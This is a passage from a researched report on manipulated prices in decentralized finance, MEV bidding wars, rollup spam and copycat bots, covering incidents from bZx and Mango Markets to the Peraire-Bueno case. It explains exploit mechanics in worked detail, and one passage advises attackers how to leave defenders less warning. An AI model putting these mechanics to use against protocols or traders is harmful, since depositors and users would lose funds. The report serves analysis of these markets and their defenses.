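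bZx's depositors lost about 2,331 ether. The trader made 1,194, or roughly $350,000, after spending two days closing the position. Much of the difference remained in the distorted pool, where an arbitrageur could earn about $286,000 by correcting the price. bZx's contracts had a check that should have cancelled the trade, but the code did not invoke it properly, so this first loss was partly an ordinary programming error.

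The incident on 18 February was closer to pure price manipulation. The collateral was sUSD, a stablecoin, which bZx priced using two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. bZx used whichever price was less favorable to the borrower and required collateral worth 150% of the loan. A trader bought sUSD on both exchanges until its price in ether on each was about two and a half times its normal value. bZx then lent 6,799 ether against sUSD that was really worth about 4,100 ether.

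We can check the general condition against the figures. The trader spent 4,418 ether on the sUSD, so producing the false price cost about 319 ether. The false price let the trader borrow about 2,700 ether more than the collateral was worth. The trader made 2,381 ether in profit, or about $635,000, and paid a transaction fee of $119.

Oosthoek blames both incidents on bZx's reliance on a single price source, but the reconstruction by Qin and colleagues shows that the second trader moved the prices at two sources. According to Oosthoek, a security researcher had warned in September 2019 that bZx accepted prices without checking them.

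Neither trader found the most profitable version of the trade. Qin and colleagues wrote a search program that, in under 13 milliseconds, found amounts that would have raised the profits to $829,500 and $1.1 million. The losses in these early incidents are therefore smaller than what a more systematic attacker could have gained from the same flaws.

### Mango Markets and the Eisenberg ruling

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg raised the price of MNGO, the token of the exchange and lender Mango Markets, and borrowed against positions that had gained value as a result. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss at $117 million and describes the exploit as a flash loan attack. However, Eisenberg used his own money, and he only had to keep the price up long enough to borrow.

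Mango's program read the market price correctly, and people could trade small amounts at the inflated price while it lasted. But a lender needs to know how much it could get by selling all the collateral if the borrower didn't repay, and the price of a small trade doesn't show that. In the pool above, with the price at 156.25 coins, someone selling a hundred tokens would receive an average of 11.57 coins each.

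Eisenberg returned $67 million to Mango's DAO in a settlement, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. In April 2024, a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three convictions.

The two commodities convictions failed on venue, the requirement that prosecutors bring a case in a place connected to the crime. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the judge found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price to obtain the loans. But he had not been in New York at the time, and prosecutors had not shown that enough of the conduct took place there.

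The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he saw no false statement. Prosecutors had argued that by pressing a button marked "borrow", Eisenberg implied that his collateral was valuable. The judge replied that the platform measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue", according to the trade publication DL News. The judge also saw no evidence that borrowers on Mango had a duty to repay, partly because Mango had no terms of service.

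The ruling does not make price manipulation legal. The court overturned two of the three convictions because of where the trial took place, and the result on the third might have been different if the platform had had written terms. Prosecutors have also appealed, as DL News' *Court dispatch* noted in March 2026, when the defendants in another crypto case cited the acquittal. But the wire fraud reasoning is a problem for anyone who relies on a program to assess a counterparty. If the program takes its own measurements and doesn't require the counterparty to state anything, the counterparty may influence the result without lying.

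### Wrong prices without a manipulated market

A protocol can also use a false price while the market is working normally. On 15 February 2026, the lender Moonwell applied a price-feed update that token holders had approved. One of the affected assets was cbETH, a token that represents ether on deposit with validators and was worth about 1.12 ether. The contract should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether to get cbETH's price in dollars. Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) reports that the new configuration left out this step, so Moonwell valued cbETH at $1.12 instead of roughly $2,200.

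Loans against cbETH suddenly appeared to have almost no collateral. Liquidation bots repaid small debts and received large amounts of cbETH, about 1,096 tokens in total. Moonwell noticed within minutes but was left with $1.78 million in bad debt. No one had paid to create the false price, and the bots profited from it just by following their usual rules.

Rekt's *Moonwell* identifies Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, as co-author of the faulty code change. On this basis, the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) classes the event as an AI incident, though it allows that a human could have made the same mistake. The co-author label shows that the model took part, but not who introduced the error or whether a developer working alone would have avoided it.

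The security auditor who first blamed the model later softened the criticism. Web3 is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the auditor thought even senior developers could have made this mistake, and that the auditor faulted Moonwell's testing instead. There is a strong case for blaming the tests, because the error made the price almost 2,000 times too low and comparing it with the previous price would have exposed the mistake.

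Moonwell lost $3.7 million to a wrong price in November 2025 and another $8.7 million to deliberate manipulation in August 2026. White reports in *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year* that an attacker drove up the price of MAMO, a thinly traded token, borrowed against it and abandoned the collateral. Better testing of price settings would not have prevented the second loss, because even a correctly configured oracle would have reported the inflated price.

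In other cases, attackers forge the message that carries the price. The trading platform Ostium lost $23.75 million in July 2026 after an intruder compromised the outside systems that supplied its prices. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) reports that the intruder made false price reports look valid, then opened and closed large positions to collect artificial profits. Ostium kept its traders' collateral in separate contracts, so the loss fell on the liquidity providers.

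A forged price update also cost Hydration, a blockchain built for DeFi, about $2.23 million in early December 2026. The attacker made a small amount of collateral appear worth billions of dollars and borrowed against it (White, *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*). Hydration paused its network and offered the attacker a 10% reward for returning the money.

An attacker who raises a price by trading in a pool pays more for each further rise, but one who can forge a price update pays no more to report a value of billions of dollars than a value of a few dollars. Hydration's loss was far smaller than the false valuation because a borrower can take no more than the protocol has available to lend.

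### What the defenses cost

Some oracles report an average over time, weighting each price by how long it lasted. A price that exists only within one transaction lasts no time, so a single flash loan cannot affect the average. An attacker has to keep the price high from block to block while other traders keep correcting it. On Ethereum, a 30-minute average covers about 150 blocks. In the example, an attacker holding the average at 156.25 could lose 50 coins in each block, or 7,500 in total, instead of 50.

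However, the average lags behind a real crash. Suppose the token's true price suddenly falls from 100 to 60. Ten minutes later, the 30-minute average is still about 86.67, so the lender offers 65 coins against a token that anyone can buy for 60. For the first 15 minutes, people can profit from the lender without manipulating anything. The lender is also late to liquidate loans. If it had lent 120 coins against two tokens, it should have started selling the collateral when the price fell past 80, but the average takes 15 minutes to fall that far. A shorter window reduces these losses but makes manipulation cheaper.

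Using several price sources raises the cost of an attack. If the lender takes the median of five prices, the attacker has to move at least three. This works only if the sources are hard to move together, and the second bZx trader moved both of the prices that bZx consulted. A thinly traded token may have only one market of any size, in which case extra sources add little. Companies that collect prices from many exchanges can help, but the protocol then has to trust their systems, and Ostium's loss shows what can happen when an intruder gets into such systems. Developers must also decide what a contract should do when its sources disagree. It can stop lending and liquidating, possibly in the middle of a crash, or it can continue with a price that may be wrong.

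Limits on borrowing reduce the attacker's gain instead of raising the cost of the attack. In the example, if the lender allows no more than 300 coins of borrowing against the token in total, manipulation loses money at every false price, provided that other traders correct the pool before the attacker can sell back to it. If the attacker can avoid that correction, the attack can still work, but the limit caps the loss at 300 coins. The limit also restricts honest customers who want to borrow more and reduces what depositors earn. The lender has to keep adjusting it, because 300 coins would be too much if half the pool's liquidity disappeared.

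A protocol can also reject prices outside a plausible range. Aave does this for wstETH, a token similar to cbETH. The exchange rate of wstETH against ether normally rises slowly, so Aave caps the rate. The cap is meant to prevent manipulation, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Aave fixes stETH oracle bug that triggered 700k in liquidations*.

On 10 March 2026, the cap itself caused harm when a newly installed program that updated it, known as a Risk Agent, set the price of wstETH about 2.85% too low. According to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, this set off roughly $26.6 million of liquidations. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) traces the error to a mismatch between a stored exchange rate and its timestamp, and counts 34 affected accounts. The borrowers' net loss was much smaller, since liquidation also pays off their debt. Liquidators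 received about 345 ether (some $700,000) more than they should have. Aave had no bad debt, and the borrowers were promised full compensation.

Chaos Labs, which ran the oracle, accepts responsibility in its *Post-Mortem* and notes that its systems had made thousands of earlier updates safely. LlamaRisk, which advises Aave on risk, wanted better testing and oversight of automated systems that can change a lender's settings. A safeguard that can override a market price is another source of prices, and it needs the same scrutiny as the source it overrides.

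### Acting on a measure that others can influence

The same condition applies to automated agents outside DeFi. An AI agent might choose suppliers by their customer ratings, but suppliers can buy fake reviews. It might match the lowest price that a competitor advertises, but the competitor may have almost nothing to sell at that price. A measure may have been accurate only while nobody had a reason to distort it, and an agent with a large budget creates that reason. Past accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a measure is safe.

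The danger grows when many agents rely on the same measure. Suppose ten lenders read the price of the example pool, and each limits borrowing against the token to 300 coins. Each lender would be safe if it were the only one, but an attacker who moves the price once can borrow from all ten, for a total of 3,000 coins. A lender could not detect this risk by checking only its own rules.

An AI agent could be better than a fixed rule at questioning an odd price reading. It might recognize that cbETH could not be worth $1.12, though a simple comparison with the previous price would also catch that error. An error of 2.85% is harder to catch because it looks like an ordinary market movement. To investigate, the agent would need more information, some of which may come from the people who benefit from the false reading.

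A safer approach is for the agent to require evidence that is more expensive to fake before it takes larger actions. Ratings may be good enough for a small order, while a large one could require a sample, a deposit from the supplier or a waiting period. Like averaging prices, a waiting period delays the agent's response when conditions really have changed and it needs to act quickly.

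## Bots competing to act first

In the example pool, the first trader to correct a price of 156.25 earns 50 coins, and anyone who comes later earns nothing. Bots therefore compete for an early place in the block, and whoever arranges the block can sell that place or take the 50 coins directly. Maximal extractable value (MEV) measures what this power is worth. Let s be the state before the block and A the available transactions, including any that the block's producer adds. Mancino and Sevim give the definition

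MEV(s, A) = max profit(s, σ)

where σ ranges over every ordering of every selection from A. If someone's purchase of 2 tokens is pending, a producer who can buy tokens elsewhere for 100 coins each can place a sale of 2 tokens right after it, so the MEV is at least 50 coins. Nobody can calculate the true maximum, because traders keep inventing strategies, so researchers increasingly measure what traders have actually earned.

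### Open bidding wars

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "miner extractable value" (MEV) and reported nine months of bids by arbitrage bots on Ethereum. Researchers later changed "miner" to "maximal" because anyone who orders transactions has the same power. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and miners usually put the transactions with the highest price per unit first. A sender could replace a waiting transaction by resending it at a higher price. Waiting transactions were visible in the public mempool, so two bots that wanted the same opportunity could watch each other's bids and keep raising their own.

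In November 2018, two bots competed for 0.79 ether, then about $267, which was available because someone had probably mistyped a price. They sent 85 bids in less than 14 seconds. The miner included bids made about five seconds into the contest, so the winner paid only $5. The loser's transaction was included in the same block but failed, and cost about $1.50. The bots kept bidding, presumably because they hadn't seen the block yet, until the price per unit of gas was 66 times the winning one. At that price, the winner's transaction would have cost about one ether, more than the 0.79 ether it was meant to capture.

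A bot can have reason to bid more than the prize when losers also pay. Suppose two bots compete for a $100 opportunity, and a failed transaction costs 30% of its bid, as it roughly did in 2018. If the block arrives when the bids are $20 and $19, the winner keeps $80, the loser pays $5.70 and the miner receives $25.70. If the bids have reached $100 and $99, the winner keeps nothing, the loser pays $29.70 and the miner receives $129.70. The bot that bid $99 therefore has reason to raise its bid to $112, since it would lose $12 by winning at that price but $29.70 by losing to the $100 bid. In general, a bot whose last bid was b dollars is better off winning at any price below 100 + 0.3b dollars than losing with that bid.

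Few auctions went that far. Daian and colleagues found that the winning bot kept a median of 65% of the revenue, and that most opportunities attracted only one bot. They put total revenue at more than $6 million, which is a lower bound because they counted only trades that were made on certain exchanges and gained in every asset within a single atomic transaction.

They also used a game model to explain how bots could avoid bidding away all their profit. In the model, two bots see each other's bids after a short delay, must raise their own bids by at least 12.5% each time, and don't know when the block will arrive. In the cooperative equilibrium, they take turns making the smallest allowed raise. If one bids early or raises by more, the other immediately bids so high that no profit remains. This threat works only if the bots notice cheating quickly. Neither bot gains by cheating when turns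 last 0.4 seconds and the delay is 0.1 seconds, which are close to the measured values. But with turns of 2 seconds and a delay of 3 seconds, a bot can gain by cheating, because the block may arrive before the other bot responds.

Over time, the bots' typical raises settled at 12.5% and 15%. Daian and colleagues interpret this as a move toward imperfect cooperation. The evidence is weak, because a bot programmed only to outbid its rival at the lowest cost would also choose the smallest raise. But in the model, rival programs can keep prices low without any agreement or any messages except their bids, and they can do this more easily when they can monitor each other closely.

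### When it pays to rewrite the ledger

Miners could also profit by replacing existing blocks. A miner normally earned 3 ether for adding a block. In early 2019, one block contained an arbitrage worth 101.6 ether, made possible by a pricing error at an exchange. Another miner could have gained far more by producing a rival version of that block and taking the trade than by adding the next block. It could have left some of the fees for other miners to persuade them to build on its version.

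Daian and colleagues also described a larger version, the time-bandit attack, in which a miner rewrites a longer stretch of history. Suppose a token rises from $1 to $3 in a day while people trade $1 million of it. A miner who rewrites that day can take the buyer's side of each trade at the old price and gain $2 million. Renting enough computing power for 24 hours would have cost an estimated $1.78 million in March 2019, leaving a profit of about $220,000. This assumes that enough computing power was available to rent and that the token kept its price after people noticed the rewrite. The calculation shows a motive for such an attack, but it isn't evidence that anyone carried one out.

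Validators later took over from miners, and once they finalize a block, replacing it is extremely difficult. A milder conflict remains, in which validators delay publishing a block to collect more valuable transactions. Mancino and Sevim cite an estimate that each extra second is worth about 0.0065 ether.

### Sealed bids and MEV-Boost

In 2021, a research organization called Flashbots gave bot owners a private channel to miners. Owners used it to send a bundle of transactions with a payment attached, instead of raising their bids in public. Rivals could not see the offer, and losing bundles stayed off the ledger and cost nothing.

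Daian and colleagues had worked out that sealed bids would leave bots with little profit. If two bots value an opportunity at $100 and can bid only in whole dollars, both should bid $99, since a lower bid would lose. One of them wins by chance and makes a $1 profit.

| How the bots compete | Winning bot | Losing bot | Block producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bids, block arrives at $20 and $19 | +$80 | −$5.70 | +$25.70 |
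| Open bids, block arrives at $100 and $99 | $0 | −$29.70 | +$129.70 |
| Sealed bids of $99, loser pays nothing | +$1 | $0 | +$99 |

The gains and losses add up to $100 in each case, and none of it goes back to the trader whose order created the opportunity.

The results matched the prediction. Mancino and Sevim report that miners with over 97% of Ethereum's computing power adopted the Flashbots software within five months, and that miners then earned more and bot owners less. But private channels did not stop bots from exploiting users. In data up to March 2022, 48% of sandwich trades went through Flashbots.

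MEV-Boost, which began operating in September 2022, extended this market to whole blocks. It separates the work of arranging a block from the validator's job of proposing it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, describe the roles:

- Searchers, who run the bots, find opportunities and send bundles to builders.
- Builders combine the bundles with ordinary transactions into a full block and offer the validator a payment for choosing it.
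- Relays check the builders' blocks and show the validator only a short summary of the one with the highest payment.
- The validator signs the summary, and the relay then releases the full block.

The relay hides the block's contents because a validator that saw them could take the trades for itself. One did so in April 2023 by exploiting a flaw in relay software. Builders must trust the relay to keep the block secret, and validators must trust it to release a valid block after they sign.

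MEV-Boost lets a small validator accept the same offers from builders as a large one. Without it, validators with the best trading software would have earned the most and could have used the money to expand. According to research that Mancino and Sevim cite, validators kept about 90% of the profits they shared with builders. By December 2025, over 92.5% of Ethereum's blocks came through MEV-Boost.

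However, the builder market became highly concentrated. In late 2022 no builder had more than 20% of it, but by September 2024 two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, had 87.7%. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) finds the builder market about 2.5 times as concentrated as mining was just before it ended. A few companies can therefore delay or exclude transactions on a network meant to have no gatekeepers.

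Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the early concentration to exclusive order flow, which is transactions sent to only one or a few builders. They identified 75 such streams, which supplied 71% of builders' trading revenue between September 2023 and August 2025. A builder needs these streams to make the best offers, but searchers prefer builders who already win many blocks. Later, the leaders' market shares no longer moved with their income from exclusive streams. Zhang and colleagues conclude that separating builders from validators inevitably leads to concentration. Evidence from one market does not establish that concentration is inevitable, but the advantages of size they describe are plausible. Ordinary users add to the problem when they send orders privately to avoid sandwich trades, because those orders may reach only some builders.

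Developers are working on the trust problem. Some builders now run in hardware designed to keep data secret even from the machine's operator, and *Boost+* (2026) puts these builders' market share at about 25%. According to Chowdhary's *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (2026), the Glamsterdam upgrade will write the split between builders and validators into Ethereum's rules. This should let builders and validators trade without a trusted relay, though it doesn't remove the advantage of exclusive orders. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that a test network will get the upgrade on 15 December 2026, but the main network has no date yet.

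### Spam on fast, cheap blockchains

Much trading has moved to rollups, blockchains that process transactions separately and post the results to Ethereum in batches. Base and Optimism, two large rollups, produce a block about every two seconds and charge very low fees. A single operator orders the transactions and keeps pending ones private. Researchers cited by Mancino and Sevim found no ordinary sandwich trades on the rollups they studied, because bots couldn't see the victims' orders.

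Bots can look for price gaps after each block, but a rival may take the opportunity first. Many bots therefore send transactions without knowing whether a profit is available. Each transaction checks several pools when it executes, trades if it finds a profit and otherwise stops. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, compare this probing with targeted search, in which a bot finds an opportunity before sending a transaction for it alone.

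Wu and Öz examined 21.4 million arbitrages on Base from June 2025 to February 2026, along with 986 million failed attempts, which they call spam. Successful arbitrages used only 1.3% of all gas on Base. Probing bots made 23% of the arbitrages but produced 95% of the spam and used 20% of the gas. They failed about 192 times for every success, compared with about three times for the other bots. The figures for each type of bot are estimates, because Wu and Öz classified each bot from a weekly sample of its successful trades and assumed it used the same method when it failed.

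Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, explain the volume of spam by free entry. Anyone can send another attempt, so attempts increase until they stop being profitable on average. In a simplified version, if an opportunity is worth R and each attempt costs c, the number of attempts n settles where

n · c = R

If each attempt costs one cent, a $100 opportunity attracts 10,000 attempts, and at most one can succeed. If each attempt costs two cents, the number falls to 5,000. The bots spend $100 in both cases, but the network does half as much pointless work at the higher price.

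The same reasoning explains why adding capacity can help less than expected. An Ethereum upgrade cut rollups' costs in March 2024, and Base then raised its capacity. By June 2025, gas spent on spam had grown 184-fold, compared with 11.4-fold for everything else. Spam started from a much lower level, but it still used about half of the capacity Base added through early 2025.

Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026) used a broader measure in *There Will Be Spam*, counting transactions that called a contract but changed nothing except the fee payment. Between September 2023 and July 2025, these made up 37% of transactions on Base and 24% on Optimism, but only 2.6% on Ethereum, where private bundling services discard most failed attempts before they reach a block. Speculative bots sent 68% of these transactions on Base and 57% on Optimism. The rest included ordinary trades that failed because the price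 had moved, and scams that put lookalike addresses in people's transaction histories.

Pahari and colleagues found that speculative bots lost money on average once the cost of failed attempts was counted. Free entry should drive average profit to zero, so the losses suggest that many owners overestimated their chances or were slow to quit.

### What new rules changed on Base

In June 2025, Base cut its target for gas per block from 70 million to 50 million. Wang and colleagues found that spam fell by 34% over the next 30 days, but other use also fell by 24%. A capacity limit reduces spam partly by making everyone compete for less space.

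On 7 July, Base introduced Flashblocks, which divide each two-second block into slices of 200 milliseconds. The early slices have little room, so a large transaction that searches many pools may have to wait while a small, targeted one goes ahead. Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before and after the change. The number of active arbitrage bots fell from 983 to 462, and the share that used probing fell from 63% to 25%. However, probing bots sent 70.5 million failed transactions in the later period, slightly more than the 68.4 million before. On average, each probing bot sent more than four times as many failed transactions per week as before.

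Flashblocks were probably not the only cause of the drop in bots. A boom in certain tokens was already ending, and the number of probing bots had fallen from 309 to 125 in the three weeks before the change. The June capacity cut also fell within the comparison period. But probing bots continued to leave after arbitrage activity recovered, which supports Wu and Öz's view that Flashblocks made probing less competitive.

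Between December 2025 and February 2026, Base next raised the cost of each attempt by introducing a minimum fee and increasing it in steps to 25 times its initial level. The share of active bots that used probing fell from 22% to 8.4%. Bots that failed often could survive if their successful trades were large enough, while those that made many attempts for small gains tended to disappear. The share of gas spent on spam also declined, though trading was quiet for part of this period.

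New markets can temporarily reverse such gains. In September 2025, the launch of two tokens attracted hundreds of probing bots, most of them active for only a week. Over four weeks, probing bots sent 147 million failed transactions. Wu and Öz think probing works best when a market is new and bots have not yet learned which routes are profitable. As the routes became familiar, targeted bots took over much of the trade.

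### Arbitrum's auction for a head start

Arbitrum, another rollup, used to process transactions in order of arrival, so bots sent many copies of the same transaction in the hope that one would arrive first. In April 2025 it introduced Timeboost, which auctions each minute separately and gives the winner's transactions a 200-millisecond head start during that minute. Bids are sealed, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If one company values the next minute at $100 and another values it at $90, the first wins and pays $90. Neither gains by bidding less than the minute is worth to it, because a lower bid could lose the auction but would not reduce the price it pays if it wins.

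In *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, Capponi and Zhu (2025) compared Arbitrum with four other blockchains during the two months before and after the change. They counted identical transactions sent within two seconds of each other. These duplicates fell on Arbitrum relative to the other blockchains, and revenue from failed duplicates and auction payments rose. A separate comparison within Arbitrum implies that duplicates fell by roughly 40%. Capponi and Zhu conclude that bidders now pay the platform some of the money they used to waste on racing.

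*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) is much more critical. In its data, which run to April 2026, three companies won 99.74% of the auctions. About 30% of transactions sent with the head start still failed, and the failure rate for all Arbitrum transactions fell only from 13.8% to 12.6%.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things over different periods. Bots can send fewer duplicates and still fail often, since a head start over other traders doesn't guarantee that a price gap will still exist. Capponi and Zhu's data end in June 2025, before competition in the auctions weakened. In early 2026, the two largest bidders began buying access from a reseller, Kairos, which won about 91% of auctions from mid-February. The average price, previously about $10 to $30 per minute, fell to $5.65. Such an auction raises substantial revenue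 only if at least two serious bidders remain. In the example, if the company that would have bid $90 buys from the reseller instead and the next bid is $5, the platform receives $5 for the same head start.

### Useful corrections and wasteful races

Many of the racing bots are useful because they keep pool prices close to those in other markets and liquidate risky loans. Probing bots do some of this work too, especially in new markets.

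Sandwich bots take money from users and give the market nothing in return. Even arbitrage bots can profit from a typing error. Daian and colleagues quote a user who asked a bot's owner, "any chance you can find it in your heart to send it back?"

The races also harm the network's other users. Open bidding raised their fees, and spam takes up capacity and storage. Pahari and colleagues report that a full history of Base occupies 9 terabytes, compared with 3.5 for Ethereum, although Base opened eight years later. Several providers of searchable blockchain data, including Etherscan, announced that they would end free automated access to Base data because of the cost of handling so many transactions.

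The benefit of correcting a price does not justify all the competition to do it. A pool's users gain when someone closes a price gap, but they gain very little if it closes a fifth of a second sooner, and nothing from the thousands of attempts that fail. On the evidence so far, sealed auctions that discard losing bids before they reach the ledger reduce this waste more than faster blocks or selling a head start, though on Ethereum they came with a block-building market concentrated among a few builders. Minimum fees also reduce the waste, but ordinary users have to pay them too.

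Some services auction the right to trade on a user's order and give the user part of the proceeds. If two bots each bid $99 for an opportunity worth $100, the user whose order created it can receive part of the winning bid.

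## Bots that copy and trap other bots

Arbitrage and sandwich bots look for openings that their owners described in advance. A bot can also make money by copying other people's transactions, and its owner doesn't need to know what those transactions are for. The bot watches the mempool for any transaction that would earn a profit and submits the same transaction with its own address as the recipient. If it pays a higher fee, its copy executes first and leaves no profit for the original.

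### A rescue lost to an unknown bot

In August 2020, a Uniswap user mistakenly sent a claim on about $12,000 of a pool's assets to the pool's own contract. Anyone who noticed could have withdrawn the money. In *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (2020), Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos describe how they tried to recover it for the owner. They feared that a withdrawal waiting in the mempool would reveal the money to copying bots. The title comes from a science fiction novel by Liu Cixin, in which any civilization that reveals its position is soon destroyed.

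They tried to disguise the withdrawal by splitting it into two transactions. The second would fail unless the first had already taken effect, so a bot that tested the second on its own would find no profit. The disguise depended on both transactions entering the same block, but in the rush they did not. Once the first was on the ledger, the second, still pending and publicly visible, would succeed on its own and make a profit. A bot copied the step that released the money.

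The money had been safe as long as nobody noticed it, and the rescue attempt drew attention to it. Flashbots' private channel to miners would have hidden the withdrawal, but it did not open until the following year.

### What copying could earn

Many traders soon protected themselves with contracts that accept instructions only from the owner's account, so a simple copy sent from another account fails. For *The Blockchain Imitation Game*, Qin, Chaliasos and colleagues (2023) built a program that could get past many of these protections and ran it on a year of past transactions, from August 2021 to July 2022. In this simulation, it made $148.96 million on Ethereum and $42.70 million on BNB Smart Chain. It prepared a copy in 0.07 seconds on average, well within the time between blocks, which was about 13 seconds on Ethereum and 3 seconds on BNB Smart Chain.

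An earlier simulation of simple copying, which only replaced the sender's address, produced a profit of $35.37 million over 32 months, or about $1.1 million a month. The newer program's profit on Ethereum averages $12.4 million a month. The comparison is rough because the market changed between the two periods, but it suggests that traders were relying heavily on protections that a better copier could defeat.

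These sums are hypothetical. Qin and colleagues assumed that the copier was also a miner and could always place its transaction ahead of the original. Several copiers would have bid against one another, as arbitrage bots do, and much of the profit would have gone to block producers. Traders would also have changed their habits after the first losses. The totals are therefore a better measure of how much money traders left exposed than of how much a copier would earn.

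Of the combined $191.66 million, $73.74 million came from 35 known attacks on DeFi protocols, 13 on Ethereum and 22 on BNB Smart Chain. The program could have taken this money in the attackers' place without any information about which transactions were thefts. It can only copy other people's transactions, so it could not have devised the attacks itself.

Qin and colleagues propose that a validator could defend victims by copying an attack as it arrives, taking the money first and returning it to them. In the simulation, all 35 attacks left enough time for this. But the defense fails if the attacker sends the transaction privately to a validator who doesn't use it. It also depends on the validator's honesty, since the validator could keep the $73.74 million instead of returning it.

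### Crowds of copiers

People can copy an attack by hand if the flaw stays open long enough. Over a few hours on 1 August 2022, hundreds of accounts emptied Nomad, a bridge that held about $190 million. About six weeks earlier, an update had made Nomad's contract accept zero as proof that a message was genuine. Like Compound's contract, it also read a missing record as zero, so it accepted messages that nobody had proved.

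After the first successful withdrawals, anyone could find one on the ledger, replace the recipient's address and send it again. The security researcher samczsun pointed out at the time that this required no knowledge of how the bridge worked. The exchange Coinbase classed 88% of the addresses involved as copycats and estimated that they took about $88 million. Some people had withdrawn money to protect it. Nomad offered to treat anyone who returned at least 90% of what they had taken as a white hat, and it got back more than $30 million.

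K3 Capital, a crypto investment manager, lost a much smaller fund in November 2026. Its sBOLD vault held $3.43 million, and the vault's pricing logic ignored collateral below a set amount. White reports that an attacker used this flaw and a flash loan to take money from the vault, and that a series of copycats followed. The vault was almost empty within minutes, and K3 Capital paused it 40 minutes after the first transactions.

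Copycats probably mattered more at Nomad than at the sBOLD vault. Participants drained the Nomad bridge through many separate withdrawals over several hours, so each new one sped up the loss. The sBOLD vault emptied so quickly that the original attacker might have taken everything alone. In that case, the copycats affected who got the money more than how much depositors lost.

Copycat bots also make recovery harder. A protocol's team can bargain with a single thief who holds all the money, but it has to persuade each of many attackers separately, and those who took a small share may expect that nobody will pursue them. K3 Capital plans to first ask the attackers to return the funds, then divide whatever comes back among the vault's investors, who are likely to receive far less than they put in.

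An attacker who makes a small trial withdrawal, or who takes the money in stages, gives everyone else a working example to copy. The attacker's safest course is therefore to take as much as possible in one transaction and to keep that transaction out of the public mempool, which leaves defenders with less warning.

### Copiers who returned the money

When attackers exploited the compiler bug in Curve's pools in July 2023, some bots took funds before the attackers could. The owner of one bot, who goes by c0ffeebabe.eth, returned 2,879 ether, then worth about $5.4 million, to Curve. Another bot drained a pool that held tokens of the lender JPEG'd before an attacker could. Its owner returned about 5,500 ether and kept roughly 610 as a 10% reward.

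These transactions looked like thefts on the ledger until the money came back, because the bots had done exactly what a thief's copying bot would do. Their owners decided afterwards to return the money. The owner of c0ffeebabe.eth might have felt sympathy for Curve's depositors, or might have feared prosecution, since the origin of the money was obvious and the account had a public name.

A protocol therefore can't rely on copying bots to rescue its funds. In the Curve incident, these bots recovered money only when they happened to be faster than the attacker and their owners chose to return it.

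### A token built to cheat its buyers

Predictable bots also make good targets. In March 2021, the trader Nathan Worsley released Salmonella, a token designed to trap sandwich bots. It worked normally when Worsley traded it, but when anyone else did, it delivered only a tenth of the stated amount while recording a transfer of the full amount.

Worsley placed large public buy orders for the token, and sandwich bots bought ahead of them. Suppose a bot paid 10 ether for 1,000 tokens. The token's contract would record a transfer of 1,000 but add only 100 to the bot's balance, and selling those would recover only a small part of the 10 ether. Worsley collected about 100 ether before the bots' owners adapted.

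The bots had relied on a standard that almost all tokens on Ethereum follow. It gives their functions the same names and inputs so that any exchange can handle any token, but it doesn't guarantee that a function does what its name suggests. Worsley's trap exploited bots that treated every token alike, which saved their owners the work of reading thousands of contracts.

An owner could have the bot try the whole trade on a private copy of the blockchain and check its balance at the end. This would catch a token that always cheats outsiders. It offers less protection if conditions in the real trade differ from those in the test, as happened to several sandwich bots two years later.

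### The Peraire-Bueno trade

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took millions of dollars from the owners of sandwich bots in roughly 12 seconds. Prosecutors put the loss at about $25 million, while *Post mortem: April 3rd, 2023 mev-boost relay incident* (Flashbots, 2023) puts it at about $20 million.

A sandwich trade uses two separate transactions, so the blockchain does not guarantee that both take effect. The bots sent theirs in bundles and relied on MEV-Boost participants to keep each bundle intact.

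In the example pool, which holds 10 tokens and 1,000 dollar coins, someone places an order to spend 1,000 coins on tokens at any price. Before that order executes, a bot spends 1,000 of its own coins and receives 5 tokens. If the other order then executes as expected, the bot can sell its 5 tokens for 1,800 coins, a profit of 800.

Now suppose the person who placed the order can rearrange the block. They remove the order and instead sell the pool 5 tokens that they bought elsewhere for 500 coins. The pool pays 1,000 coins for them because the bot has pushed the price up. The bot is left with 5 tokens that are worth 500 coins but for which it paid 1,000. It has lost 500 coins, and the person who set the trap has gained them.

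The real trades were far more lopsided. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that prosecutors at trial showed a bot paying $2.3 million in stablecoins for tokens worth $8.25. The brothers had used eight bait orders. An order with no price limit makes almost any purchase ahead of it look profitable to a bot, because the bot expects the order to push the price higher still.

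To rearrange a block, the brothers needed one of their own validators to propose it. ForkLog reports that they had 16 validators. Ethereum had roughly 560,000 that month, so one of the brothers' 16 would propose a block about once every five days. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, prosecutors alleged that the brothers also planned for months, studied how their targets traded and set up shell companies.

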